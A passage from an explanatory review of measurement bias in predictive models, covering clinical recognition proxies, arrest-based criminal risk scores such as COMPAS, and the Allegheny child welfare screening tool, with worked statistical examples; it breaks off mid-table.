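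They propose that developers choose a *recognition proxy* in advance, meaning a recorded event, such as the first relevant test order, that suggests doctors have noticed a problem. A developer who wants to show that a model predicts a later outcome before doctors notice anything should test it on predictions made before that event. If the developer also claims that the model recognises a problem already present, Yang and colleagues recommend three tests:

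1. Reviewers judge at several points in time whether the records available by then show that a patient is departing from the expected recovery. They don't know what happened later, and the cases include patients who recovered normally.
2. The developer compares the model's predictions with these judgements, checking calibration and counting false alarms.
3. The developer checks whether the model's alerts came before the recognition proxy, then repeats the analysis with other proxies.

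Suppose reviewers see no problem in the records at 06:00 but see one at 12:00, and the doctor orders a culture at 20:00. An alert at 15:00 would come five hours before the culture order, which is the proxy for recognition. An alert at 05:00 would count as a forecast, because the problem was not yet recognisable. An alert at 09:00 would be ambiguous, because the problem became recognisable at some unknown time between 06:00 and 12:00.

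Yang and colleagues have not yet applied the three tests to data. The tests also depend on the proxy, because a nurse may be worried about a patient hours before anyone orders a medical test. They are better suited to illnesses that doctors recognize late than to those they miss altogether. If doctors suspected nothing and so ordered few medical tests, reviewers will have little evidence and may miss the illness too. A model that also missed it would then appear correct.

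## Criminal risk scores: arrest as the measure of offending

Researchers could scan the brains of a random sample of people to find out how many strokes doctors missed, but they can't do the same for offences the police missed, because no test can reveal whether someone committed a burglary last year.

Courts and parole boards in the United States use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial, how severely to sentence and when to grant parole. Courts and prisons in the UK use similar tools. These decisions depend on whether a person will commit another crime. Nobody has a full record of the crimes people commit, so developers train the scores to predict whether the police will arrest the person again, often within a year or two. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), the best model gets just under 70% of these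 predictions right, but that figure measures how accurately it predicts arrests rather than crimes.

### From an offence to an arrest

An offence leads to an arrest only if the police learn of it, identify a suspect and decide to arrest that person. The National Crime Victimization Survey, a representative survey of US households, suggests that the police heard about two in five violent crimes in 2019. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) found that, among crimes known to police in 16 states, about half of the assaults and a quarter of the rapes and robberies led to an arrest. If the police hear about two in five assaults, about one assault in five leads to an arrest.

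A yes/no record of rearrest is most likely to miss occasional offenders. If each offence has an independent 20% chance of leading to an arrest, the record will identify 20% of people who commit one offence and 67% of those who commit five. Very frequent offenders seem to have a lower risk of arrest per offence, but they commit so many offences that at least one arrest is still likely. Someone who commits 100 offences with a 2% risk each has an 87% chance of being arrested at least once.

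Past arrests, one of the main inputs to risk scores, have the same faults. The person who committed 100 crimes would have two arrests on file on average, only one more than someone arrested for their only offence. The police also arrest some people who have done nothing wrong.

Arrest rates also vary by type of crime. Suppose two people each have a 20% chance of committing one more crime, which would be a rape for one and an aggravated assault for the other. Even if the police hear about both crimes, arrest rates of 24% for rape and 50% for aggravated assault mean that their risks of rearrest are 4.8% and 10%. Fogliato and colleagues warn that scores trained on rearrest could therefore encourage unwarranted leniency towards sex offenders. They suggest either correcting for the difference or building tools for a single type of crime, as some developers have done for violence between partners.

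### Whether arrest rates differ by race

The evidence of racial bias is strongest for drug offences. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys suggesting that White people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, yet Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe a study of Seattle, where the police concentrated on certain areas and so arrested a higher proportion of the Black people delivering drugs than of the White people. Another study they describe measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much people sped.

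Many researchers regard arrests for violent crime as much less biased. The police have less discretion over these arrests, and the racial mix of the people they arrest roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe in surveys. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that there are data on who gets arrested but no reliable data on who commits crimes. That is fair for most offences but too strong for violent crime, because victims often see the offender and surveys reach many victims who never went to the police. Still, a match in national averages could hide large differences between places or types of crime.

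Studies that test arrest as a proxy for offending also need to compare each racial group's arrests with the number of crimes it committed, not with its population, because a comparison with population mixes differences in policing with differences in offending. *Not as Simple as It Looked* (2024) makes both comparisons for violent arrests in Cincinnati.

Fogliato and colleagues compared arrests with crimes on a much larger scale. They used reports that police agencies sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016, limited to incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. The table shows the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

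| Offence | Incidents | White offenders | Black offenders | Average gap within a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

For assault and robbery, the police were more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. Much of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, the police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but combining the two areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points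 between those rates. Detroit has the same effect on the figures for Michigan.

If its inputs distinguished the two cities, a risk score for all of Tennessee would therefore rate people who commit assaults in Memphis as about half as dangerous as those who commit them in Nashville. Correcting the score by race would be a mistake here, because the error depends on the city.

Location does not fully explain the racial differences in arrest. After adjusting for weapons, injuries, the victim's race, the police agency's size and other factors, Fogliato and colleagues found that White offenders had 27% higher odds of arrest than Black offenders for robbery and 3–4% higher odds for assault. There was no significant difference for rape or murder. But these estimates changed with the mix of cases. When the victim was White, White offenders were usually more likely than Black offenders to be arrested,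 but this difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that no single number from such a regression describes the effect of race.

An earlier study of similar data also found that incidents with Black offenders were less likely to end in an arrest. But when Black and White people had committed a crime together, the police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offenders. This comparison is a better test of how the police treat individuals because the offenders took part in the same incident, though crimes that people commit together may not be typical of crime in general.

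Fogliato and colleagues offer two main explanations for the low arrest rates in areas with many Black offenders. The police may put less effort into less serious crimes against Black victims, or residents with good reason to distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate with them. The data contain little information on cooperation, so the study can't separate the two. Agencies may also record crimes differently. If some leave out incidents that did not lead to an arrest, their arrest rates will look too high.

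The study's biggest limitation is that it includes only crimes the police already knew about. Other research suggests that people report crimes against Black victims more often. Since most violent crimes involve people of the same race, this would offset some of the lower arrest rate for Black offenders. The data also count most Hispanic people as White. They don't identify individual offenders, so they can't be used to measure how often a person who reoffends escapes arrest.

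### How many hidden offences would change a fairness finding

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as White ones. Supporters of the score replied that it was calibrated, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates. Researchers later proved that when rearrest rates differ between groups, a score generally cannot be calibrated for both groups and also have equal error rates.

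Both sides measured errors against rearrest. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova asked how many *hidden reoffenders*, people who committed another crime without being caught, would change the conclusions. To simplify the analysis, they assumed that there were no false arrests and that only White reoffenders were hidden. The number can also represent how many more White than Black reoffenders go undetected, and they extended the results to cases where both groups include hidden reoffenders.

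Suppose 40 of 100 White defendants are rearrested, and another 12 reoffend without an arrest. In the COMPAS data, 12 per 100 would make the White reoffending rate equal to the Black rearrest rate. Suppose also that the score rated 4 of these 12 people as high-risk. The error rates on rearrest below are close to the real ones for White defendants:

| | Judged by rearrest | Judged by reoffending |
|---|---|---|
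| Non-offenders rated high-risk (false positives) | 14 of 60, or 23% | 10 of 48, or 21% |
| Offenders rated low-risk (false negatives) | 19 of 40, or 48% | 27 of 52, or 52% |
| People rated high-risk who offended | 21 of 35, or 60% | 25 of 35, or 71% |

Black defendants already had more false positives and fewer false negatives than White defendants, so both gaps grow. In general, White defendants' true false positive rate is lower than the observed one if the score rated more than 23% of the hidden reoffenders as high-risk, and their true false negative rate is higher if it rated more than 48% of them as low-risk. At least one of these conditions must hold, so at least one gap must grow. This undermines the common view that the gaps in error rates are just a side effect of different reoffending rates. If the true reoffending rates were equal, the gaps in error rates could be larger than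 the observed ones.

Evidence of calibration is also sensitive to undetected reoffending. COMPAS passed a standard statistical test that compares Black and White rearrest rates at each of its ten score levels. It would have failed if just 20 White defendants at level 8 had reoffended without being rearrested. When Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova limited how many such defendants there could be at any one level, the total needed for COMPAS to fail rose only to 30.

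The figure of 20 is a worst case, because it places every hidden reoffender where the rates already differed most. In a simpler test that fits one racial difference across all scores, COMPAS might fail if 4% of White defendants were hidden reoffenders, and would fail at about 7%, however they were distributed. These percentages are a better guide to how much undetected crime would overturn the finding.

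Hidden offences could also make a fair score look unfair. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing records and tested it on 55,031 people. It overestimated rearrest risk for White offenders relative to Black offenders. (One passage in the paper reads "underestimates", but the regression results show the opposite.) The records included 13,552 White offenders who were rearrested. If another 1,001 had reoffended without being arrested, or 6.9% of the new total, the score would pass the calibration test. If the state lowered White offenders' scores to match their arrests, it could be correcting an error that didn't exist and widening the racial gap in scores.

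Uncertainty about hidden offences also makes overall accuracy hard to judge. The AUC of COMPAS was about 0.69 for both groups. If 12% of White defendants were hidden reoffenders, the true AUC for that group could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84.

Arrest records alone are little help in estimating how many offences they miss. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova tried two standard methods on the COMPAS data. One assumes that some people are certain to reoffend, so if the highest predicted risk of rearrest is 85%, the records must miss 15% of reoffenders. The other assumes that everyone's behaviour is perfectly predictable. For White defendants, the first method estimated that the records miss 12–18% of reoffenders, and the second 54–55%. Neither assumption is realistic, and the estimates are useful mainly as a warning.

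The direction of the error is also uncertain. For drug offences, arrest data may miss more White reoffenders, as the analysis assumes. For robbery and assault, the police data suggest that arrests may miss more Black reoffenders, at least among crimes the police know about. A fairness audit that combines all types of arrest could contain both errors.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to 14 datasets and finds that even small measurement biases can make a fairness audit meaningless. Measures that compare outcomes among people with the same prediction were more sensitive to biased outcomes than false positive and false negative rates were.

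Cofone and Khern-am-nuai address the claim that making COMPAS fairer would make it less accurate and so endanger the public. They point out that this accuracy is measured against biased arrests. They are right that a model can become less accurate at predicting arrests without becoming less accurate at predicting crime. But showing that a fairer model predicts crime better would require good evidence about who offends, which they say does not exist.

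### When leaving out a feature improves predictions

Developers usually give a model every feature they have, on the view that it will ignore those that don't help. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that this can backfire when the model learns from a proxy. Let Y be the true outcome, Y' the proxy, X the features already in the model and Z a feature that the developer might add. Write Ŷ(X) and Ŷ(X,Z) for the best predictions of the proxy without and with Z, and D for the change in a person's prediction when the developer adds Z. The proof has three steps:

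1. Since Ŷ(X,Z) = Ŷ(X) + D, the new squared error is (Ŷ(X) − Y)² + D² + 2D·Ŷ(X) − 2D·Y.
2. Among people with the same X, Ŷ(X) is constant and D averages zero, because adding Z raises some people's predictions and lowers others' around the same average. The term 2D·Ŷ(X) therefore averages zero.
3. Subtracting the old squared error and averaging over everyone leaves:

change in mean squared error = E[D²] − 2E[D·Y]

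Because E[D²] is never negative, adding Z can help only if it tends to raise predictions for people whose true outcome is higher than that of others with the same X. If it moves predictions the wrong way, or in a way unrelated to the true outcome, it makes them worse.

The result is easiest to apply when Z enters the prediction as a simple weighted term. If Z is positively related to the proxy, given X, its weight is positive. If Z is also negatively related to the true outcome, given X, then E[D·Y] is negative and the developer should leave Z out. The same is true if Z is negatively related to the proxy and positively related to the true outcome, given X.

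Adding a feature Z increases the error in predicting the true outcome Y if Z's covariances with Y and the proxy Y' have opposite signs, but it can also do so when both are positive. If the weight on Z is w, the change in error equals w × [Cov(Y', Z | X) − 2Cov(Y, Z | X)], with both covariances averaged over X. A feature with a positive weight therefore reduces error only if its covariance with the true outcome is more than half its covariance with the proxy.

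### Neighbourhood and past arrests

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a model of crime and policing. Z is the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood. The model has two periods, past and future, and in each:

Behaviour = b × Z + other causes

Arrests = a × Z + c × Behaviour + chance

Here, a is the effect of policing on arrests among people who behave the same way, b is the relationship between neighbourhood and behaviour, c is the effect of behaviour on arrests, and d is the covariance between the other causes of behaviour in the two periods. (These are α, β, γ and δ in the paper.) Every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so predicting the average for everyone gives a mean squared error of 1.

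Suppose neighbourhood is unrelated to behaviour, so b is 0, and a, c and d are all 0.4. The covariances in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' appendix then give these errors:

| Prediction | Error on future arrests | Error on future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The average for everyone | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trained on arrests, using past arrests | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| Trained on arrests, using past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.835 | 1.140 |
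| Trained on behaviour, using past arrests and neighbourhood | 1.006 | 0.970 |

Adding neighbourhood makes the model much better at predicting arrests, but its predictions of behaviour become less accurate than predicting the average for everyone. Its ranking of people also becomes almost useless, as the correlation between its predictions and future behaviour falls from 0.16 to 0.03.

If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there, and will probably commit fewer in future. But the police are more likely to arrest that person again. Given past arrests, neighbourhood is therefore positively related to future arrests and negatively related to future offending, and the theorem implies that a model should leave it out.

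The last row of the table shows that neighbourhood does contain useful information. A model trained on behaviour would give it a weight of −0.08, while the model trained on arrests gives it +0.37. But when error is measured against arrests, the model trained on behaviour has the highest error in the table, so a developer with only arrest data would reject it.

With the other values unchanged, adding neighbourhood makes predictions of behaviour worse not only when b is zero but until it reaches about 0.38. The two relationships have opposite signs only until b reaches about 0.09, so a developer who checked only the signs would often keep a feature that makes those predictions worse.

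### Tests on felony cases and health records

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model on age and number of past arrests, and another that also knew whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Both predicted rearrest. Since nobody knew who had really reoffended, the researchers simulated it with this formula:

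log-odds of a future offence = −1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρ × (1 if the district was heavily policed)

The number ρ represents the difference in offending between heavily policed districts and other districts, among people of the same age with the same number of past arrests. For example, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of reoffending outside a heavily policed district. If ρ is −0.5, the chance in a heavily policed district is 31%.

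The model without location ranked people better by AUC when ρ was negative, and the model with location did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. This confirms that the theorem's logic applies to a more realistic set of people and a different measure of accuracy, but it can't show whether real courts should leave location out, because the researchers chose the value of ρ. Heavier policing of the same behaviour would make ρ negative, while local conditions that lead people to commit more crime would raise it.

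The health data provide a better test because they contain a more direct measure of need than cost. Using the synthetic version of the care-management records, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future cost. One used all 150 predictors, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic information. They then counted how many patients selected by each model had at least three chronic conditions the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size, and also selected more Black patients.

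This is good evidence that leaving features out can improve a model trained on a poor proxy. It doesn't show that each of the 22 predictors did harm, because the researchers removed them together. A hospital with data on chronic conditions could also train the model on those conditions directly. Excluding features is most useful when a developer has no good measure of the true outcome, but that is also when it is hardest to know which ones to exclude.

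### Keeping the feature and modelling arrests

Mikhaeil and colleagues argue that developers can do better by keeping neighbourhood and modelling how it affects arrests. They call their version a *leakage model*, because some crime "leaks" out of the record. It has the same structure as the arrest model above, but treats behaviour as a latent variable and estimates it from arrests and neighbourhood. It assumes an arrest does not change a person's later behaviour, though a developer could add such an effect.

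If the developer knows the four numbers, the best prediction of future behaviour is:

b × Z + k × (past arrests − (a + bc) × Z)

The first part is the expected behaviour for that neighbourhood. The second raises the prediction if the person has more arrests than is usual there and lowers it if they have fewer. The weight k depends on how strongly behaviour affects arrests and how persistent behaviour is. In the example where b is 0, k is 0.19 and the prediction is 0.19 × (past arrests − 0.4 × Z).

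In Mikhaeil and colleagues' simulations, the leakage model predicted behaviour better than both models trained on arrests at every value of b they tried, and about as well as a model trained on behaviour itself. Its errors were also unrelated to the level of policing. Dropping neighbourhood from a model trained on arrests doesn't achieve this, because past arrests still reflect policing. In the example, the model that uses only past arrests overpredicts behaviour by 0.09 for someone whose neighbourhood is policed one standard deviation more than average. Adding neighbourhood increases the overprediction to 0.40.

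But the leakage model had a large advantage, because Mikhaeil and colleagues gave it *priors* (starting assumptions) for b and c that were centred on the true values with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The simulations therefore show how well the method can work when developers already understand the arrest process, but a court would not have that knowledge.

### What arrest data cannot determine

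Substituting the equation for behaviour into the one for arrests shows why the leakage model needs outside information:

Arrests = (a + bc) × Z + c × (other causes of behaviour) + chance

Arrest data determine the total a + bc, but not how much of it comes from policing and how much from behaviour. They also determine the covariance between past and future arrests, which is (a + bc)² + c²d. (The corresponding formula in Mikhaeil and colleagues' appendix leaves out the c².) These two quantities are not enough to find four unknowns. The following explanations predict exactly the same arrests:

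| | Policing differs between neighbourhoods | Behaviour differs between neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| a, effect of policing on arrests | 0.4 | 0 |
| b, neighbourhood and behaviour | 0 | 0.5 |
| c, effect of behaviour on arrests | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| d, persistence of behaviour | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Total relationship of neighbourhood to arrests | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Covariance of past and future arrests | 0.224 | 0.224 |
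| Best weight on neighbourhood for predicting behaviour | −0.08 | +0.46 |
| Error on behaviour of the arrest model without neighbourhood | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Error on behaviour of the arrest model with neighbourhood | 1.14 | 0.75 |

A developer training a model on arrests should leave neighbourhood out if policing explains the difference in arrests between neighbourhoods, but leaving it out is a serious mistake if behaviour explains the difference. More arrest data would not help the developer tell which explanation is right.

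This is another case of partial identification, like estimating the prevalence of a disease from graders whose errors may be related. If neither policing nor neighbourhood has a negative effect, the data in this example restrict b to between 0 and about 0.85, since a higher value would require behaviour to be more persistent than is mathematically possible. But almost every view that people hold about crime and policing is consistent with some value in that range.

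Wrong assumptions can quickly cancel out the leakage model's advantage. Mikhaeil and colleagues tested wrong values of b and c and found that either could reduce accuracy, but that getting b right was essential for avoiding errors related to policing. Under the prediction formula, if the developer's value of b is too high by 0.2, the model overpredicts behaviour by 0.2 for each standard deviation of policing, and its mean squared error rises by 0.2², or 0.04. A wrong value of c mostly changes k, so the model gives a person's arrest record too much or too little weight but does not systematically penalise a neighbourhood.

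When b is 0, a perfectly specified leakage model has an error of 0.970, compared with 0.978 for simply dropping neighbourhood. Misjudging b by about 0.095 erases this difference. On accuracy alone, dropping neighbourhood is therefore the safer choice if the developer is fairly sure that b is close to zero but can't say how close. The better reason to use the leakage model is that it requires the developer to state an assumption about b, which stays hidden when a model is trained directly on arrests.

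As with the diabetes thresholds, a developer can try several values of b, but in this example the predictions would vary widely. Suppose a neighbourhood's level of policing is one standard deviation above average. For a resident with the usual number of past arrests for that neighbourhood, the formula reduces to b, so the resident's predicted behaviour could be anywhere from average to 0.85 standard deviations above it.

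Surveys that ask people about their own offending could narrow the range, much as blood tests provided error rates for diabetes diagnoses. But Fogliato and colleagues note that these surveys have mostly covered young people in particular places, such as Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. Using them to set b for adult defendants elsewhere would also require assuming that neighbourhood and offending are related in the same way there.

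## Child welfare screening: decisions that change the outcome and its measurement

In child protection, an investigation can prevent the harm that a risk score is supposed to predict. It also makes officials more likely to notice any harm that still happens. The leakage model of crime includes the assumption that an arrest does not change a person's later behaviour, and a similar assumption about investigations would be hard to defend.

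### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016. When someone reports suspected mistreatment of a child, call screeners decide whether to "screen in" the report and send an investigator, or "screen out" the report and close it. State law requires an investigation of alleged physical or sexual abuse, so screeners have a choice only about other reports, such as those of neglect, truancy or parents' drug use.

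The tool combines county records on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, mental health and births into a score from 1 to 20. Under the current rules, a score of 18 or more makes investigation the default if the household includes a child under 16 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). A score of 12 or less makes closing the report the default if every child is at least 7. Supervisors can override either default, and investigators never see the score.

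The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool showed screeners the higher of two scores. One predicted whether the child would have to leave home within two years because of a serious safety problem. The other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if screeners closed the first report. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain why they dropped the second score in late 2018. Repeated reports could come from a custody dispute, and Black children are more overrepresented among new reports than at any later stage of a case. The second score also added nothing to the first when the developers compared both with hospital records of injuries.

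The tool now predicts only court-ordered removal from home. Removal is closer to serious harm than a new report is, but it is still a decision by officials. Some children suffer harm that nobody discovers, and a judge may remove a child who would have been safe at home. Even when removal prevents harm, it is recorded as a bad outcome. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", although the model predicts removal, which is only a proxy for harm.

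The developers trained the model on only the 45,801 of 82,211 records in which screeners had ordered an investigation. The model therefore estimates the risk of removal after an investigation, while a screener needs to know what would happen without one.

### Checking the score against hospital records

Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on removals may predict how the system responds to a family rather than the danger to the child. To test this, they linked the reports to records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. The table shows how much higher the odds of a later hospital visit were for children with high-risk reports than for other children. The researchers included cancer as a placebo, because a score that measures the risk of abuse should not predict it.

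| Reason for the visit | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer (placebo) | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The injury results are evidence that the score reflects danger as well as officials' habits. But the developers' conclusion that it identifies the risk of "abuse-related injuries only" is too strong. Among non-Black children, a high-risk report predicted cancer visits slightly better than it predicted injuries from abuse, and the 95% interval for cancer, 1.16 to 2.43, does not include the value that would mean no relationship. Cancer is rare in children, so this could be due to chance, or high-scoring families may use the hospital more.

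The score also predicted injuries less well for Black children. Removal or hospital visits may be a worse measure of danger for them than for other children.

### Evaluations, criticism and the county's replies

The best argument for the tool is that screeners did poorly without it. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, screeners used to investigate almost half of the lowest-risk reports and close a quarter of the highest-risk ones. A similar model in California also did better than the checklist caseworkers there used. Of the 7% of children whom the model rated most at risk, 74.9% later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group chosen by the checklist. Both comparisons, however, rely on agency records to measure risk.

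The county's evaluations have the same limitation. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action, and a closed report as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. By this standard, closing a report is accurate even if the child is being mistreated, as long as nobody makes another report in that time.

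*Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), the county's summary of a second study by the same researchers, compares about 31,000 children from before the county adopted the tool with about 20,000 from 2019 to 2021. Screeners investigated more high-risk reports and fewer low-risk ones. Removals within six months of an investigation fell significantly, but not after reports of abuse, for which screeners don't use the score. The later period included the first year of the Covid pandemic, when teachers had fewer chances to notice mistreatment. A fall in new reports or removals could therefore mean that fewer children were harmed or that people noticed less of the harm.

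Much of the public dispute concerns race. *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises an American Civil Liberties Union analysis which found that the tool led to higher screen-in rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) found that the tool reduced racial gaps. By the county's account of the study, the gap in screen-in rates among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points, and the gap in removals after an investigation fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points. Two of the study's three authors had helped to build the tool.

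Both findings can be true, because a tool can rate Black families as riskier and still produce smaller racial gaps than screeners did alone. Neither shows whether the remaining gap matches a difference in danger to children. A randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, is more informative, because it measured hospital stays for injuries, an outcome that child welfare staff don't control. The racial gap in those stays fell by 56%.

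Other critics object to using removal from home as the model's target. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* argues that a caseworker's opinion of risk can sometimes explain most of the variation in which children are removed, so a score trained on removals may repeat that opinion while appearing more objective. The county lists a version of this objection in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). In discussion groups, parents, lawyers and social workers also said that such tools extend surveillance of families and that the money would do more good if given directly to families. The county replied that these concerns did not appear justified and that the participants had not been shown the evidence on racial gaps. That reply answers the claim that the tool worsens disparities, but not the objections about surveillance and spending.

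The tool remains in use, and by 2024 Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties were using similar ones.

### How an investigation affects harm and its record

Suppose that 20% of a group of similar children would come to harm without an investigation, and 10% with one. Without an investigation, the county's records capture 55% of the harm and wrongly show harm to 5% of unharmed children. Investigators look more closely, so with an investigation the records capture 90% of the harm but also wrongly show harm to 10% of unharmed children. The recorded rates are then:

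without an investigation: 0.55 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 15%

with an investigation: 0.90 × 10% + 0.10 × 90% = 18%

Investigations halve the harm, yet the records suggest that they increase it.

A screener deciding whether to investigate needs the figure of 20%. If the county investigated half of these children at random, a developer could arrive at several other answers:

| What the model learns from | Predicted risk |
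|---|---|
| Records of all the children | 16.5% |
| Records of children the county did not investigate | 15% |
| Records of children the county investigated | 18% |
| True harm to all the children | 15% |
| True harm to children the county did not investigate | 20% |

Using the right children with faulty records gives 15%, and so does using perfect records for all the children. Making either correction alone gives a worse answer than making neither. Training on investigated children, as the AFST's developers did, comes closest of the wrong answers here, but only because two errors partly cancel out. Investigations reduced the actual harm, while closer scrutiny and false alarms inflated the recorded harm.

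### Five sources of target variable bias

In their causal framework, Guerdan and colleagues use *target variable bias* as a general name for the ways in which a recorded outcome can differ systematically from the one decision-makers care about. They identify five sources:

| Source | What goes wrong | Possible example in child welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The record differs from the true outcome | Nobody notices a child's neglect |
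| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | Help after an investigation prevents an injury, so the family looks low-risk in the data |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only after one of the decisions | The county learns whether a child would enter foster care only if it investigates |
| Selection bias | Past decisions depended on people's features, so the data cover some groups poorly | Screeners rarely investigated truancy, so a model has few such cases to learn from |
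| Confounding | Something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome | A caller describes an alarming scene, so the screener sends an investigator, and the child really is in more danger |

Measurement error can affect any outcome, including a grade for a photograph of the eye. The other biases arise only when the decision affects the outcome, as it does in child welfare screening.

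The framework also separates two kinds of decision that need different predictions. A county offering help needs to know the risk to a family without that help, while a court considering bail needs to know the risk if it releases the defendant. Guerdan and colleagues put the AFST in the first group because its developers wanted to measure the "latent risk" to a child before the county steps in.

### Predicting the outcome of each decision

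Guerdan and colleagues propose a counterfactual prediction method that corrects for measurement error, intervention effects and selection bias together. It starts from *potential outcomes*, which are the outcomes a person would have under each possible decision. Y₀ is whether a child would come to harm if the county closed the report, and Y₁ is whether the child would come to harm if the county investigated. Y'₀ and Y'₁ are what the records would show in each case. The county sees only one of the four, Y'₀ if it closed the report or Y'₁ if it investigated.

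To predict Y₀, the developer trains a model on closed reports, using the error rates for closed reports. The method leaves the labels alone and adjusts the loss, as Nagaraj and colleagues did with clinical data. Let L₁ be the ordinary loss, or penalty, if the child came to harm and L₀ the penalty if the child did not. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The corrected penalties are:

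if the record shows harm: [(1 − FPR) × L₁ − FNR × L₀] / (1 − FPR − FNR)

if the record shows no harm: [(1 − FNR) × L₀ − FPR × L₁] / (1 − FPR − FNR)

Take a child from the example with a predicted risk of 20%, and use squared error as the penalty. L₁ is then (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and L₀ is 0.2², or 0.04. For closed reports, FPR is 0.05 and FNR is 0.45, so the corrected penalties are:

if the record shows harm: (0.95 × 0.64 − 0.45 × 0.04) / 0.5 = 1.18

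if the record shows no harm: (0.55 × 0.04 − 0.05 × 0.64) / 0.5 = −0.02

The corrected penalties average to the true ones, although a negative penalty makes no sense for a single child. The records show harm for 55% of harmed children, whose average penalty is 0.55 × 1.18 + 0.45 × (−0.02) = 0.64, the same as L₁. They also show harm for 5% of unharmed children, whose average penalty is 0.05 × 1.18 + 0.95 × (−0.02) = 0.04, the same as L₀. Training on the faulty records with the corrected penalty therefore works, on average, like training on the truth. The best prediction for this group rises from the recorded rate of 15% with the ordinary penalty to 20% with the corrected one.

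The next step deals with selection bias. Closed reports are not typical of all reports, because screeners chose which ones to close. The method therefore weights each closed report by the share of all reports that screeners closed, divided by the share they closed among reports with the same features. If screeners closed half of all reports but only 20% of those involving a parent recently in jail, each closed report of that kind counts 2.5 times.

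The method assumes that every kind of report has some chance of either decision, which rules out reports of abuse, since the county must investigate them all. It allows error rates to differ between decisions but not between families who received the same decision, although Guerdan and colleagues say developers could combine it with methods that allow for differences between groups. The most demanding assumption is that nothing missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome. That is doubtful for call screening, because screeners act on what callers tell them.

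### Estimating unknown error rates

A county rarely knows its error rates. Because the method assumes constant rates for each decision, recorded risk is a straight-line function of true risk, and two known points fix the line. Guerdan and colleagues call such knowledge an *anchor*, and describe three kinds:

- With a minimum anchor, some people have no risk at all, so the lowest recorded risk equals the false positive rate.
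- With a maximum anchor, some people are certain to have the outcome, so the highest recorded risk equals 1 minus the false negative rate.
- With a base rate anchor, the average true risk is known from another source.

Any two of these are enough. But a developer can't check an anchor against the records, and a wrong anchor makes the predictions wrong too. Suppose that in the example the highest true risk without an investigation is 85%, but the developer assumes it is 100%. The highest recorded risk is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 47.5%, so the developer estimates a false negative rate of 52.5% instead of 45%. The corrected risk for the group is then 23.5% instead of 20%.

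### How the method performed in tests

Guerdan and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people, for whom they knew the true outcomes both with and without an intervention. The table shows how often each model, trained on 60,000 of these people, correctly predicted what would happen without an intervention. The column headings give the error rates in the records of people who received no intervention. The records of people who received one contained no errors.

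| Model | FPR 0%, FNR 40% | FPR 20%, FNR 20% | FPR 40%, FNR 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects neither problem | 54.2% | 54.9% | 46.8% |
| Uses true outcomes but ignores the decision | 61.6% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
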